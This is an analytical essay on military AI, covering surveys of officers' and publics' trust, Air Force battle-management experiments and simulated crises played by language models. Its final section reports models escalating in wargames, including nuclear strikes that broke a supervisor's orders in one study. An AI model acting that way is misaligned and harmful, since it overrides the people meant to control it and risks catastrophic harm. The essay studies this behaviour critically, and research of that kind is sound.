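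Lushenko justifies the scenario by arguing that ground forces are decisive for the strategic outcome of a large war. The same is true of rifles and fuel lorries, but a question about those would not be a study of strategic judgement. Two years earlier, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) described what is evidently the same survey as a study of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war. The fuller text at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports the same month, colleges, nine features and remarks by officers, and applies the results to "the battlefield".

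He argues that the results extend to strategy because senior officers are responsible for turning tactical actions into campaigns and campaigns into strategic results, so they may judge AI by the same considerations at every level. He invites scholars who disagree to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. His earlier experiment gives them some grounds to disagree, since support for machine oversight was much lower when only the level changed. Perhaps officers apply the same standards at every level but expect software to meet them less often in strategy. The conjoint survey can't distinguish that from a separate objection to strategic AI, because level of command was not among its nine features.

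### British officers and American cadets

Lushenko cites a study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues (2025) as a sign that his findings hold abroad. By his account, the officers, who were attending the Joint Services Command and Staff College, drew on largely the same factors when they considered AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. But the study's title, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, indicates that its subject is human augmentation, the use of technology to enhance soldiers' bodies or minds. Officers' views of drugs or implants are at best indirect evidence of how far they would trust a program that recommends a ceasefire.

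In November 2023, Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers at the war college did, and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission. On the podcast Lushenko and colleagues recorded in 2024, he added that cadets can be trained to trust machine-run tactics about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. Taken literally, this means that cadets trust strategic AI more than they trust a machine in command of a fight, the reverse of the usual claim. A single spoken remark is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that people always trust strategic uses least.

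These surveys all record what people say about a hypothetical system. People may follow a machine's advice more readily than their answers suggest. Researchers have examined this possibility with cadets at West Point.

### What nine publics accept

The public is more accepting of military AI than the debate about "killer robots" suggests. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely").

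| Degree of automation, as the survey classifies it | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

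In every country, average support was higher for the three non-lethal uses than for the three lethal ones. The gap was widest in the European countries and narrower in China and Taiwan, where people were more favourable to military AI in general. The three non-lethal uses received similar ratings. Among the lethal uses, target identification received the most support, followed by attack suggestions. The autonomous system was the least popular of all six uses in every country.

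Even so, few publics rejected the autonomous lethal system. Its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The survey described it as a defence system, which may have raised its ratings. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

The first two rows of the table are both decision support as defined earlier, because a person can reject a suggested attack or a proposed target. Support may therefore have fallen between these two lethal examples because respondents dislike software that recommends killing, as opposed to software that finds things. It may also have fallen because attack suggestions during combat leave less time for checking than a list of targets for future air strikes. The survey changed both the software's task and the setting, so its results cannot separate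 the two explanations.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people's general opinion of AI predicted their support for its military use better than their ethical views did. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with almost half a point more support. Hawkish views on military force were the next strongest predictor, at about a sixth of a point. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support across the six uses taken together, though people who held it were less supportive of the autonomous lethal system.

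More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some may think AI is too dangerous to leave to an enemy, while others may see it as important for both good and ill. They note that they cannot tell from a survey taken at one moment which explanation is right.

Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so two Germans might differ much more than the average German and the average American did. The sample did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of war with these systems.

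Earlier polls of Americans also focused on weapons and their control. In the studies that Lushenko reviews, Kreps and colleagues (2023) found that the public was more supportive of AI when it was accurate and had less control. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) found that the prospect of hitting the wrong target did the most to reduce approval of fully autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2016) found that support for such weapons rose when they protected soldiers.

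None of the six uses of AI in the nine-country survey is strictly strategic. Finding supply routes and targets could serve a single strike or a whole campaign, and the other uses are for combat. Nobody asked the 9,000 respondents whether AI should advise a government on starting a war, expanding one or accepting terms to end it. Adam Henschke, a philosopher who joined Lushenko on the podcast, predicted that civilians would deeply distrust an invading army if they believed AI made its strategic decisions, even if the army obeyed the laws of war. He may be right, but the survey did not test his prediction.

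### What commanders say in public

Senior officers have voiced caution about AI while their civilian leaders want it adopted faster. In May 2026, the Associated Press reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa that troops had to be very careful about how they brought AI into "the delivery of lethality".

Bradley was concerned about killing the wrong people. He could see a future in which AI determines which targets to hit, provided that humans are confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". This condition is demanding, but it allows more automation than many of the officers in Lushenko's conjoint survey would. One of them wrote that AI should never have the final say on whether to go ahead. Bradley was speaking about lethal force, and AP did not report him saying anything about advice on strategy.

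His colleagues described more modest uses. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the command's top enlisted official, expected AI to take over administrative tasks, and its acquisition chief, Melissa Johnson, said the aim was to enhance operators' judgement, not replace it. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations troops, told Congress that during the Iran war his troops' AI "bots" turned top-secret intelligence into versions at the lower secret classification within seconds, so that drone operators could have it. An unnamed Pentagon official, asked about Bradley's remarks, spoke instead of tools that help troops identify and strike targets sooner.

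Helen Toner of CSET told AP that the public underestimates how cautiously the US military treats new technology. She said commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian deaths and mistaken targets. On her account, this caution is part of ordinary professional competence and would apply to any unproven weapon, so it does not imply a special objection to using AI in strategy.

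Former commanders also differ in how wary they are. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in 2024 that soldiers could one day sip coffee in their offices while an AI system managed robotic war machines far away. Lushenko quotes the passage as an example of leaders taking their troops' trust for granted.

The explicit argument for stricter limits on AI in strategy comes from writers on military affairs. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* warns of a "minotaur drift", in which people who work with generative AI gradually let it direct them. The article would rule out such direction by AI at the strategic level and allow it at the operational and tactical levels only by deliberate choice. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who took part in the podcast, similarly thought "Win this war" was the wrong level of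 command to give an AI. Both would limit AI according to the level of the decision, which Bradley did not do.

### Level, autonomy or lethality?

Full autonomy is the most consistent source of distrust. In the conjoint survey, it reduced officers' trust, especially in systems meant to carry out strikes. Among the public, support dropped most sharply when a fully autonomous machine could also kill. A commander who wants officers to accept a targeting tool would therefore do well to keep a person in charge of the strike, at any level of headquarters. The exception to this distrust is Lushenko's first experiment, in which officers supported machine-run tactics. The promise of speed may have outweighed their doubts.

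Whether AI is used for lethal force clearly affects the public's trust in it. It has less effect on the trust of officers, who are trained to use force and seem to care more about whom it harms. Officers' trust differed by 0.07 between strikes and intelligence work, less than a quarter of the difference between the most and the fewest civilian casualties. Much of the apparent unease about lethal AI may be unease about mistakes, which better accuracy could relieve.

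There is less evidence that officers' trust depends on the level of decision, and it mostly concerns machines in command. Officers were markedly less willing to support AI that ran a war than AI that ran a battle. None of the published figures here directly compares the two levels for software that only advises a human decision-maker. The claim that officers welcome AI advice on tactics but resist it on strategy is therefore a reasonable guess. Some people argue that officers should think that way.

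A better experiment would describe the same language model to two groups of officers. One group would read that the model ranks launchers for a commander to strike, and the other that it ranks terms for a president to offer. Both groups would read that a person makes the final choice. Even then, officers who distrusted the model's advice on terms might be reacting only to its lack of a track record.

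## Which parts of command can AI do well?

The best public evidence that AI can plan comes from the US Air Force, which has been comparing software with trained crews in Las Vegas since April 2025. Each experiment in the series, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), covers a small part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Companies get a week or two to write software for that part, and crews work through simulated problems with and without it so the Air Force can compare the results.

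### Ten plans in eight seconds

| Experiment | Task | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide what could be done about an object on the map | Decisions seven times faster; errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | Answers in under ten seconds; accuracy on par with people's |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build a complete course of action | Up to 90% faster; 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

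*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how battle managers in DASH-1 first worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the companies' prototypes. The programs produced three times as many valid answers as the crews had alone. But the crews had already practised on the first scenario, which may explain some of the gain in speed.

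The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that in the DASH-2 experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that the software had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff needed 16 minutes for three, but he cautioned that some of the ten would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated the difference in speed as 400-fold.

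The general gave an example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A program might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can block the sensor's view of the target. He blamed the two-week schedule and expected later versions to account for such factors.

An error like that is easy to miss, because the aircraft, the weapon and the target all look right. The department mentioned one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid, and said a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90%. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, so if 30% were invalid, an officer would have to weed out 90 bad options before every strike.

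The most impressive result is from DASH-3, where the problems included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, fewer than half of which were viable, while the software took under a minute. Organisers watched for hallucinations, the invented facts that language models sometimes produce, and found none.

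Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). He had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants received a briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers, and some forgot parts of it under stress. The company with the best tool had spent time tidying every spreadsheet and rewriting the text so that its software could use them.

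The 97% score also comes from the best of several tools, and Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans. The simulation did not fully model weather. Organisers announced its effects manually, such as an airfield closure, so the result does not show that anyone had fixed the problem with infrared weapons and cloud.

The comparison is still informative, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems when they are tired and rushed, and a program that retains all 20 pages would help them. DASH-3 does not show whether the software would beat an experienced joint staff or cope with data that nobody had cleaned. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could carry out.

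In May 2026 the Air Force joined several steps together by linking tools from different companies, so that the output of one became the input of the next. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in that time. Two months later, DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that analysts were still working through the data. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that a Space Force officer led the crew in another sprint in July. That sprint also took place in an unclassified setting, according to a caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, so the tools have yet to be proven on the networks and data that crews use in war.

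### How a program builds a course of action

A course-of-action generator starts with much the same material as a staff officer, including the commander's intent, lists of friendly forces, and tables showing how likely each weapon is to defeat a given target.

The May 2026 experiment divided the next steps among three programs. In the launcher war, one program would take a launcher that analysts had found and list possible actions against it, such as bombing it or jamming its communications. Another would rank the aircraft, missiles or jammers best suited to each action. A third would take the top pairing, add the support it needed throughout the attack, and do the same for the next pairing. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different support for refuelling, reconnaissance and suppressing air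 defences, so each becomes a separate course of action.

The plans then have to work against an enemy. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out a design for this but does not test it. A language model interprets the operational plan, while other software analyses the terrain, assesses the enemy's capabilities and predicts what the enemy will do. The system runs each candidate plan through a wargame before anyone chooses one. The three South Korean researchers warn that everything depends on the prediction of the enemy's plan. An otherwise flawless plan can fail if the software expects the launchers to stay in the woods and they move into a city.

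Finally, the program scores and ranks the plans. Suppose the wargame predicts that plan A will destroy nine launchers and lose two aircraft, and that plan B will destroy seven launchers and lose half an aircraft on average. If the commander considers an aircraft worth one launcher, A scores 9 − 2 = 7 and B scores 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so A ranks first. If he considers an aircraft worth two launchers, A scores 5 and B scores 6. B ranks first whenever he values an aircraft at more than about 1.33 launchers. The ranking therefore depends on how much he values an aircraft, which can't be calculated from radar data.

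Ohlund compared the software's job to that of a good staff officer, who has no authority over space or cyber weapons but prepares those options for the general who does. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, reaches a similar view of COA-GPT, an experimental course-of-action generator. Gallitelli writes that AI can speed up planning, produce more options and reduce the load on staffs, but does not think mathematics can capture war's uncertainty.

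### The headquarters work that CSET would automate

Much of a headquarters' work has little to do with inventing plans. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET report by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), selects two jobs because they take a lot of data, people and coordination, and hold up everything else while staff finish them.

One part of command that AI can do well is supplying ammunition to Army artillery. Maven has helped artillery units fire sooner, so they also run out of shells sooner. To resupply them, staff must piece together information on stocks, planned targets, available lorries and road conditions, partly from unit reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to plan deliveries and keep an up-to-date draft of the ammunition order for a commander to review and send.

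The other is the joint air tasking cycle, the process that turns a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. It takes 72 hours, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors saw General Tommy Franks's frustration at having to wait three or four days to move a couple of dozen targets up the list.

| Stage | Hours before the missions begin | Role proposed for AI |
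|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | None here; mostly strategic, so left to a separate paper |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Keep all information on targets in one shared system |
| Matching weapons to targets | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Gather the facts; leave the planning to experienced people |
| Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, together with matching | Produce the schedule |
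| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Generate the documents for people to review |

Allocating aircraft is the clearest case for automation. FedEx and UPS already use algorithms to assign parcels to vehicles and plan their routes, and matching bombs and bases to targets is a similar mathematical problem. Adding one late target can force changes to dozens of other missions, which computers can easily trace but people struggle to work out in time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think this stage might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18, but the software does not yet exist. Unlike parcel firms, military planners must also account for enemy attacks.

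They expect the data to be harder to get than the algorithms. For example, a target might call for a particular cruise missile, and a squadron might have two suitable aircraft and two pilots available. Unless the system also has the pilots' qualifications, it cannot determine whether either is qualified to fire that missile, and someone has to call the squadron. Such details are often kept in local spreadsheets whose owners are reluctant to share them.

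The two authors doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets, which was the task in DASH-2. The cloud error supports that doubt. The DASH-3 result counts against it, since a viable plan needs a suitable weapon, but that result came from clean data and a simulation with little weather. Their division of labour looks sensible for now, although this is the doubt that better software is most likely to remove.

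Besides automation bias, they warn that leaders may cut a headquarters' staff so far that it cannot cope when the software fails. A planning cell of 20 people could not quickly go back to doing the work of 2,000 by hand.

The paper sets strategic guidance aside but still gives AI some role in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that decision support could warn a combatant commander about unusual enemy behaviour and suggest ways to deter it, a much harder job than scheduling tankers.

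### Prediction is not judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which means using data to fill in missing information, from judgement, which means deciding what matters and therefore why a prediction is worth having. They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Both may be lacking in war, so they expect armed forces that rely on AI to depend more on people.

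In the example of the two plans, the numbers of launchers destroyed and aircraft lost are predictions, and the value of an aircraft is a judgement. Once the commander has made that judgement, software can apply it to 300 plans as easily as to two.

Tactical and strategic decisions both involve prediction and judgement. A tactical commander makes a judgement when weighing a strike on a fleeing target against the lives of people nearby. A president deciding whether to continue a war needs many predictions, such as how long the supply of interceptor missiles will last, and AI might make some of them well. But strategic decisions tend to depend on the predictions with the worst data and the judgements people agree on least.

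Logistics provides more data for AI to learn from than strategic crises do. An army makes thousands of ammunition deliveries, and forecasts can be checked against each one. Few governments have had to respond to the bombing of their capital, and those that have differ in their weapons, allies and leaders. In its 2025 report on AI for military decisions, CSET notes that data about war is scarce in general. It suggests that traditional intelligence work, which can draw on a richer understanding of the context, may sometimes be more valuable. It also considers uncertainty about what the enemy will do impossible to eliminate.

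Enemies also try to corrupt what data there is. A crew that learns how software finds launchers will put out decoys. At the strategic level, a government may bluff about what it would fight for or hide how close it is to giving in. Gallitelli (2025) also identifies predictability as an unsolved problem. An enemy with a similar program could run it on the same situation and prepare for the plan it recommends.

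Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said at an event in November 2026 that wargame designers did not really know how to represent the fog of war, even for their own side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports his suggestion that simulated personas of commanders might help. David Deptula, a retired general, pointed out at the same event that China has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. A persona of a Chinese commander would therefore have to be based largely on doctrine, exercises and American guesses. It could still be useful for practice, as long as users did not mistake its fluent answers for intelligence about Beijing.

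Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023). They argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from many past cases, while command relies on abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a few puzzling clues. Suppose the launchers in the example stop firing. The enemy may have run out of missiles, be signalling that it wants to talk, or be saving missiles for a larger attack. Hunter and Bowen do not think that more data or computing power will enable AI to work out which explanation is right. They apply their argument to tactical as well as strategic command.

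That claim seems too sweeping. In DASH-3 the best program did well on unfamiliar tactical problems, though it had a clear briefing and did not have to work out what the enemy was thinking. A language model can also list possible explanations for the silence. It is less clear that anyone could tell which explanation is right before the president has to act.

### A good detector that is usually wrong

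Even a purely predictive task can become much harder at the strategic level because the event to be predicted is so rare. Suppose a classifier detects 99.9% of hostile vehicles and raises a false alarm over 0.1% of harmless ones. If one in five of 100,000 vehicles on a battlefield is hostile, the classifier correctly flags 19,980 of the 20,000 hostile ones and wrongly flags 80 of the 80,000 harmless ones, so about 99.6% of its alarms are right.

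Suppose software with the same error rates warns a president of surprise attacks, and a real attack occurs on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Over 100,000 days, the software will almost certainly detect the one attack. It will also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

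where *p* is the share of cases that are real, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the two examples *d* and *f* are identical, and only *p* differs.

Better software would help by lowering *f*. To be as trustworthy as the vehicle classifier, the attack warning would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one quiet day in 25 million, or once in about 68,000 years. Even a much weaker claim would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on no more than one quiet day in 100,000, testers would have to watch the system for about 300,000 quiet days, or more than 800 years, without seeing one. They could simulate the days instead, but the result would then depend on the simulation's accuracy.

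An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of attack about a thousandfold. That justifies waking people up and checking other sensors, but not striking first. Choosing the response is a judgement that weighs the harm of missing an attack against the harm of starting a war by mistake.

The calculation also assumes that there is no crisis. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 100, and about 91% of alarms would then be right if the error rates stayed the same. But the false-alarm rate might rise, because frightened governments move their forces in ways that look like preparations for attack. Someone therefore has to judge the political situation before deciding how much to trust an alarm, and a mistake in that judgment is most serious in nuclear early warning.

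### No agreed score, and no second attempt

The planners hunting launchers have a fixed aim, but the people above them may not agree on one. The president may want a quick end to the war, the defence secretary may want the enemy government gone, and an ally may care mostly about keeping its ports open. There is no common measure for weighing these aims against each other, so a model asked for the best strategy must use somebody's priorities, even if nobody has written them down.

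Requiring leaders to write down their priorities could be useful. A staff could use a model to estimate what each aim would require, and the president might discover that toppling the enemy government would take more munitions than the country has. But the estimates would not determine which aim should take priority. Governments also sometimes leave their aims vague on purpose, to hold an alliance together or leave the enemy a way out, and they change them as the war goes on.

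Strategic choices are also hard to reverse, which makes the usual ways of improving software safety less effective. CSET recommended in 2025 that units certify their systems regularly, examine the people who operate them in lethal operations, and appoint an officer to record errors and near misses. Those rules suit a launcher detector, which makes enough mistakes in a month for people to learn from. Few governments make enough decisions about ending wars to learn this way, and they may not recover from the first serious error. Even a program that gave better advice than a human adviser nine times in ten would not be worth the risk if its advice the other time started a nuclear war.

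### Gallipoli, Vicksburg and Move 37

Human leaders also make terrible strategic decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite Napoleon's invasion of Russia and Churchill's Gallipoli campaign, along with tactical errors such as the 2015 US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz. Sceptics need to address this, because a rule against using AI in strategy leaves those decisions to people with a poor record.

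AI could help at any level of command when leaders fail because they get the facts or the arithmetic wrong. A supply model might well have shown Napoleon that he could not feed his army on the way to Moscow, but not whether Moscow was worth the risk. When leaders fail out of vanity, or because they want the wrong thing, a better forecast helps only if they are willing to accept it.

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) argues that AI could also find operational and strategic plans that people would overlook. It starts with Ulysses Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant cut loose from his supply lines and marched deep into enemy territory, which his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought reckless, and he won. The paper's modern parallel is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned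 out to be pivotal.

Hill and Blair expect the most creative plans to be the hardest to explain. Any explanation the software gave might be reassuring but unrelated to how it reached the plan. They therefore propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. People would have more reason to trust a plan if the systems agreed, and a human would step in if they didn't. They borrow the idea from artillery, where a mission goes ahead only when separate calculations of the firing data match.

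The idea can work very well for prediction. If two attack-warning systems had the error rates given earlier and made their mistakes independently, both would raise a false alarm on only one quiet day in a million, and about 91% of their joint alarms would be right, compared with 1% for a single system. But if they had learned from the same data and always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 1%. Real systems would fall somewhere between these two cases, and it would be hard to determine where.

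The analogies are weaker for strategy. Go has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and an undisputed winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn what works. Artillery crews can see where the shell lands. If three models agree that the president should offer terms, it may be only because they share an assumption about the enemy. The Vicksburg example also describes a plan that worked. Judging whether commanders should trust baffling plans would require counting the reckless ones that failed. Sherman had also served with Grant and had reasons to trust him.

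The case is stronger for using AI to suggest more options, as some planning teams already do with language models. Advisers can discard the foolish suggestions and may benefit from a good one, such as an offer made through a neutral country. But they must understand a suggestion well enough to judge it, which rules out the unexplainable plans that interest Hill and Blair most.

In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, leaders slowed down to question the AI's advice. Hill and Blair, who cite the simulation, treat this delay as a problem. It would be one for an air defence crew, but an extra hour of argument may be the software's most useful contribution when a government is deciding whether to widen a war.

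### What better models would change

Models have become far better at reasoning since Hunter and Bowen published their article in 2023. Newer models can work through a long problem in steps and revise an answer that does not fit the evidence, which weakens the claim that AI can only extend old patterns. This progress also makes today's planning errors a poor guide to the future, since developers know how to fix mistakes like failing to account for clouds.

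The scarcity of past wars is harder to overcome because it limits both what a model can learn and how well people can test its advice. A better model might learn more from a few cases, as a good historian does, but there would still be just as few wars to test it against. Testing might even be harder if the model's arguments became so persuasive that users could no longer spot the weak ones. Deception will also remain a problem, since the enemy can buy or build better models too.

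Even perfect prediction would not settle disputes over aims. If a president knew exactly what each choice would lead to, he would still have to decide how many of his own soldiers' lives a freer government abroad was worth, and other people could reasonably disagree with him.

The argument from political responsibility does not depend on the quality of the advice. A leader who widens a war puts at risk people who had no say in the decision, and they are entitled to hear the reasons and to remove the leader if the reasons are bad. Congress can question a president and voters can remove one, but they cannot do this to a language model, and nobody elected the company that built it.

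One fair objection is that presidents already depend on unelected advisers and on intelligence they cannot check themselves. But they remain responsible for how they use it, and the same would be true of advice from software. Under this argument, a president may therefore consult AI but may not let its answer settle the matter, and has strong reason not to act on a plan without being able to explain it. A legislature could not weigh "three models agreed" as a reason. An artillery commander is in a different position because someone else has set his objective and he can point to thousands of shells that landed where calculated.

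## How do language models act in simulated crises?

There have been too few wars to test a language model's strategic advice on, so researchers use invented crises. They have a model play a government or advise one, and count how often it chooses threats or force. The models have often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes. These results need careful interpretation because a game's rules, script and list of available actions can push any player to escalate.

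### How a simulation runs

The best-known simulation design comes from Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly rebuilt it and describe it in detail in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Copies of one language model play eight imaginary countries, each with its own history and aims, over 14 simulated days of a crisis. Each day, a program sends every copy a description of the world as its country sees it, and the copy picks actions from a menu of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then works out the consequences and writes the summary that opens the next day.

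Each country's escalation score is based on fixed points for its actions, from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear strike.

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people score a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. The simulations started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the team ran each one ten times. All five models escalated early on, none de-escalated over the 14 days, and GPT-4-Base escalated most. The sudden escalations followed no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear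 actions were rare outliers.

These models are now several generations old. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including o1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer. Better reasoning did not remove the risk, and the simulations included nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues had national-security experts and language models play the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the result more strongly, saying that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.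 The comparison is valuable because the experts faced no real consequences either, so the lack of stakes does not obviously explain the difference. Few other studies have a human baseline.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Many of the recent headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI come from a tournament that Payne, of King's College London, ran between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, six between each pair and one by each model against itself. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

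In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move, and finally announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

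| Share of its games in which a model reached each band | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threats against cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95%). This figure is best read as a maximum, because his "tactical use" band includes every action scoring 450 or more, and two of those, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. A game in which one side made such a threat without having fired a nuclear weapon would therefore count as nuclear use.

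All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because Payne's program had replaced its choice with a more extreme one. The program made such replacements to simulate the fog of war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance, depending on how risky the player had judged the situation, of being replaced with one up to three steps more extreme. A forum post about this rule was titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, based on the two accidental wars and the one chosen.

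No model chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, in 329 turns of play. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of moves. Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the "tactical use" band in one game in six and won none against other models. With one, it reached that band every time and won 75% of games. Payne suspects that training on human feedback had given the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. The deadline scenarios also had different plots, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. Either way, a tester who had seen only the games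 without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 much more restrained than it was.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules penalized concessions. After each turn, territory went to the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A player that pulled back alone would always lose territory. Real leaders sometimes gain from a concession, for example by keeping an ally or getting a blockade lifted, but these games had no such reward. The models' refusal to concede may therefore have been competent play under the rules.

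In the first-strike scenario, both sides were told that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In the regime-survival scenario, the leadership faced prison or execution and was advised that "all options must be considered". One of the two leaders was also described as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so when a model in that role praised its own unpredictability, it was partly following its instructions.

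Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style, so the script cannot explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved so differently. This is a good defence of his comparison between models, but a weaker one of the overall level of escalation he reports, because every game had the same territory rule.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the crisis passed without war, although there were nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war. In the third version, they instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

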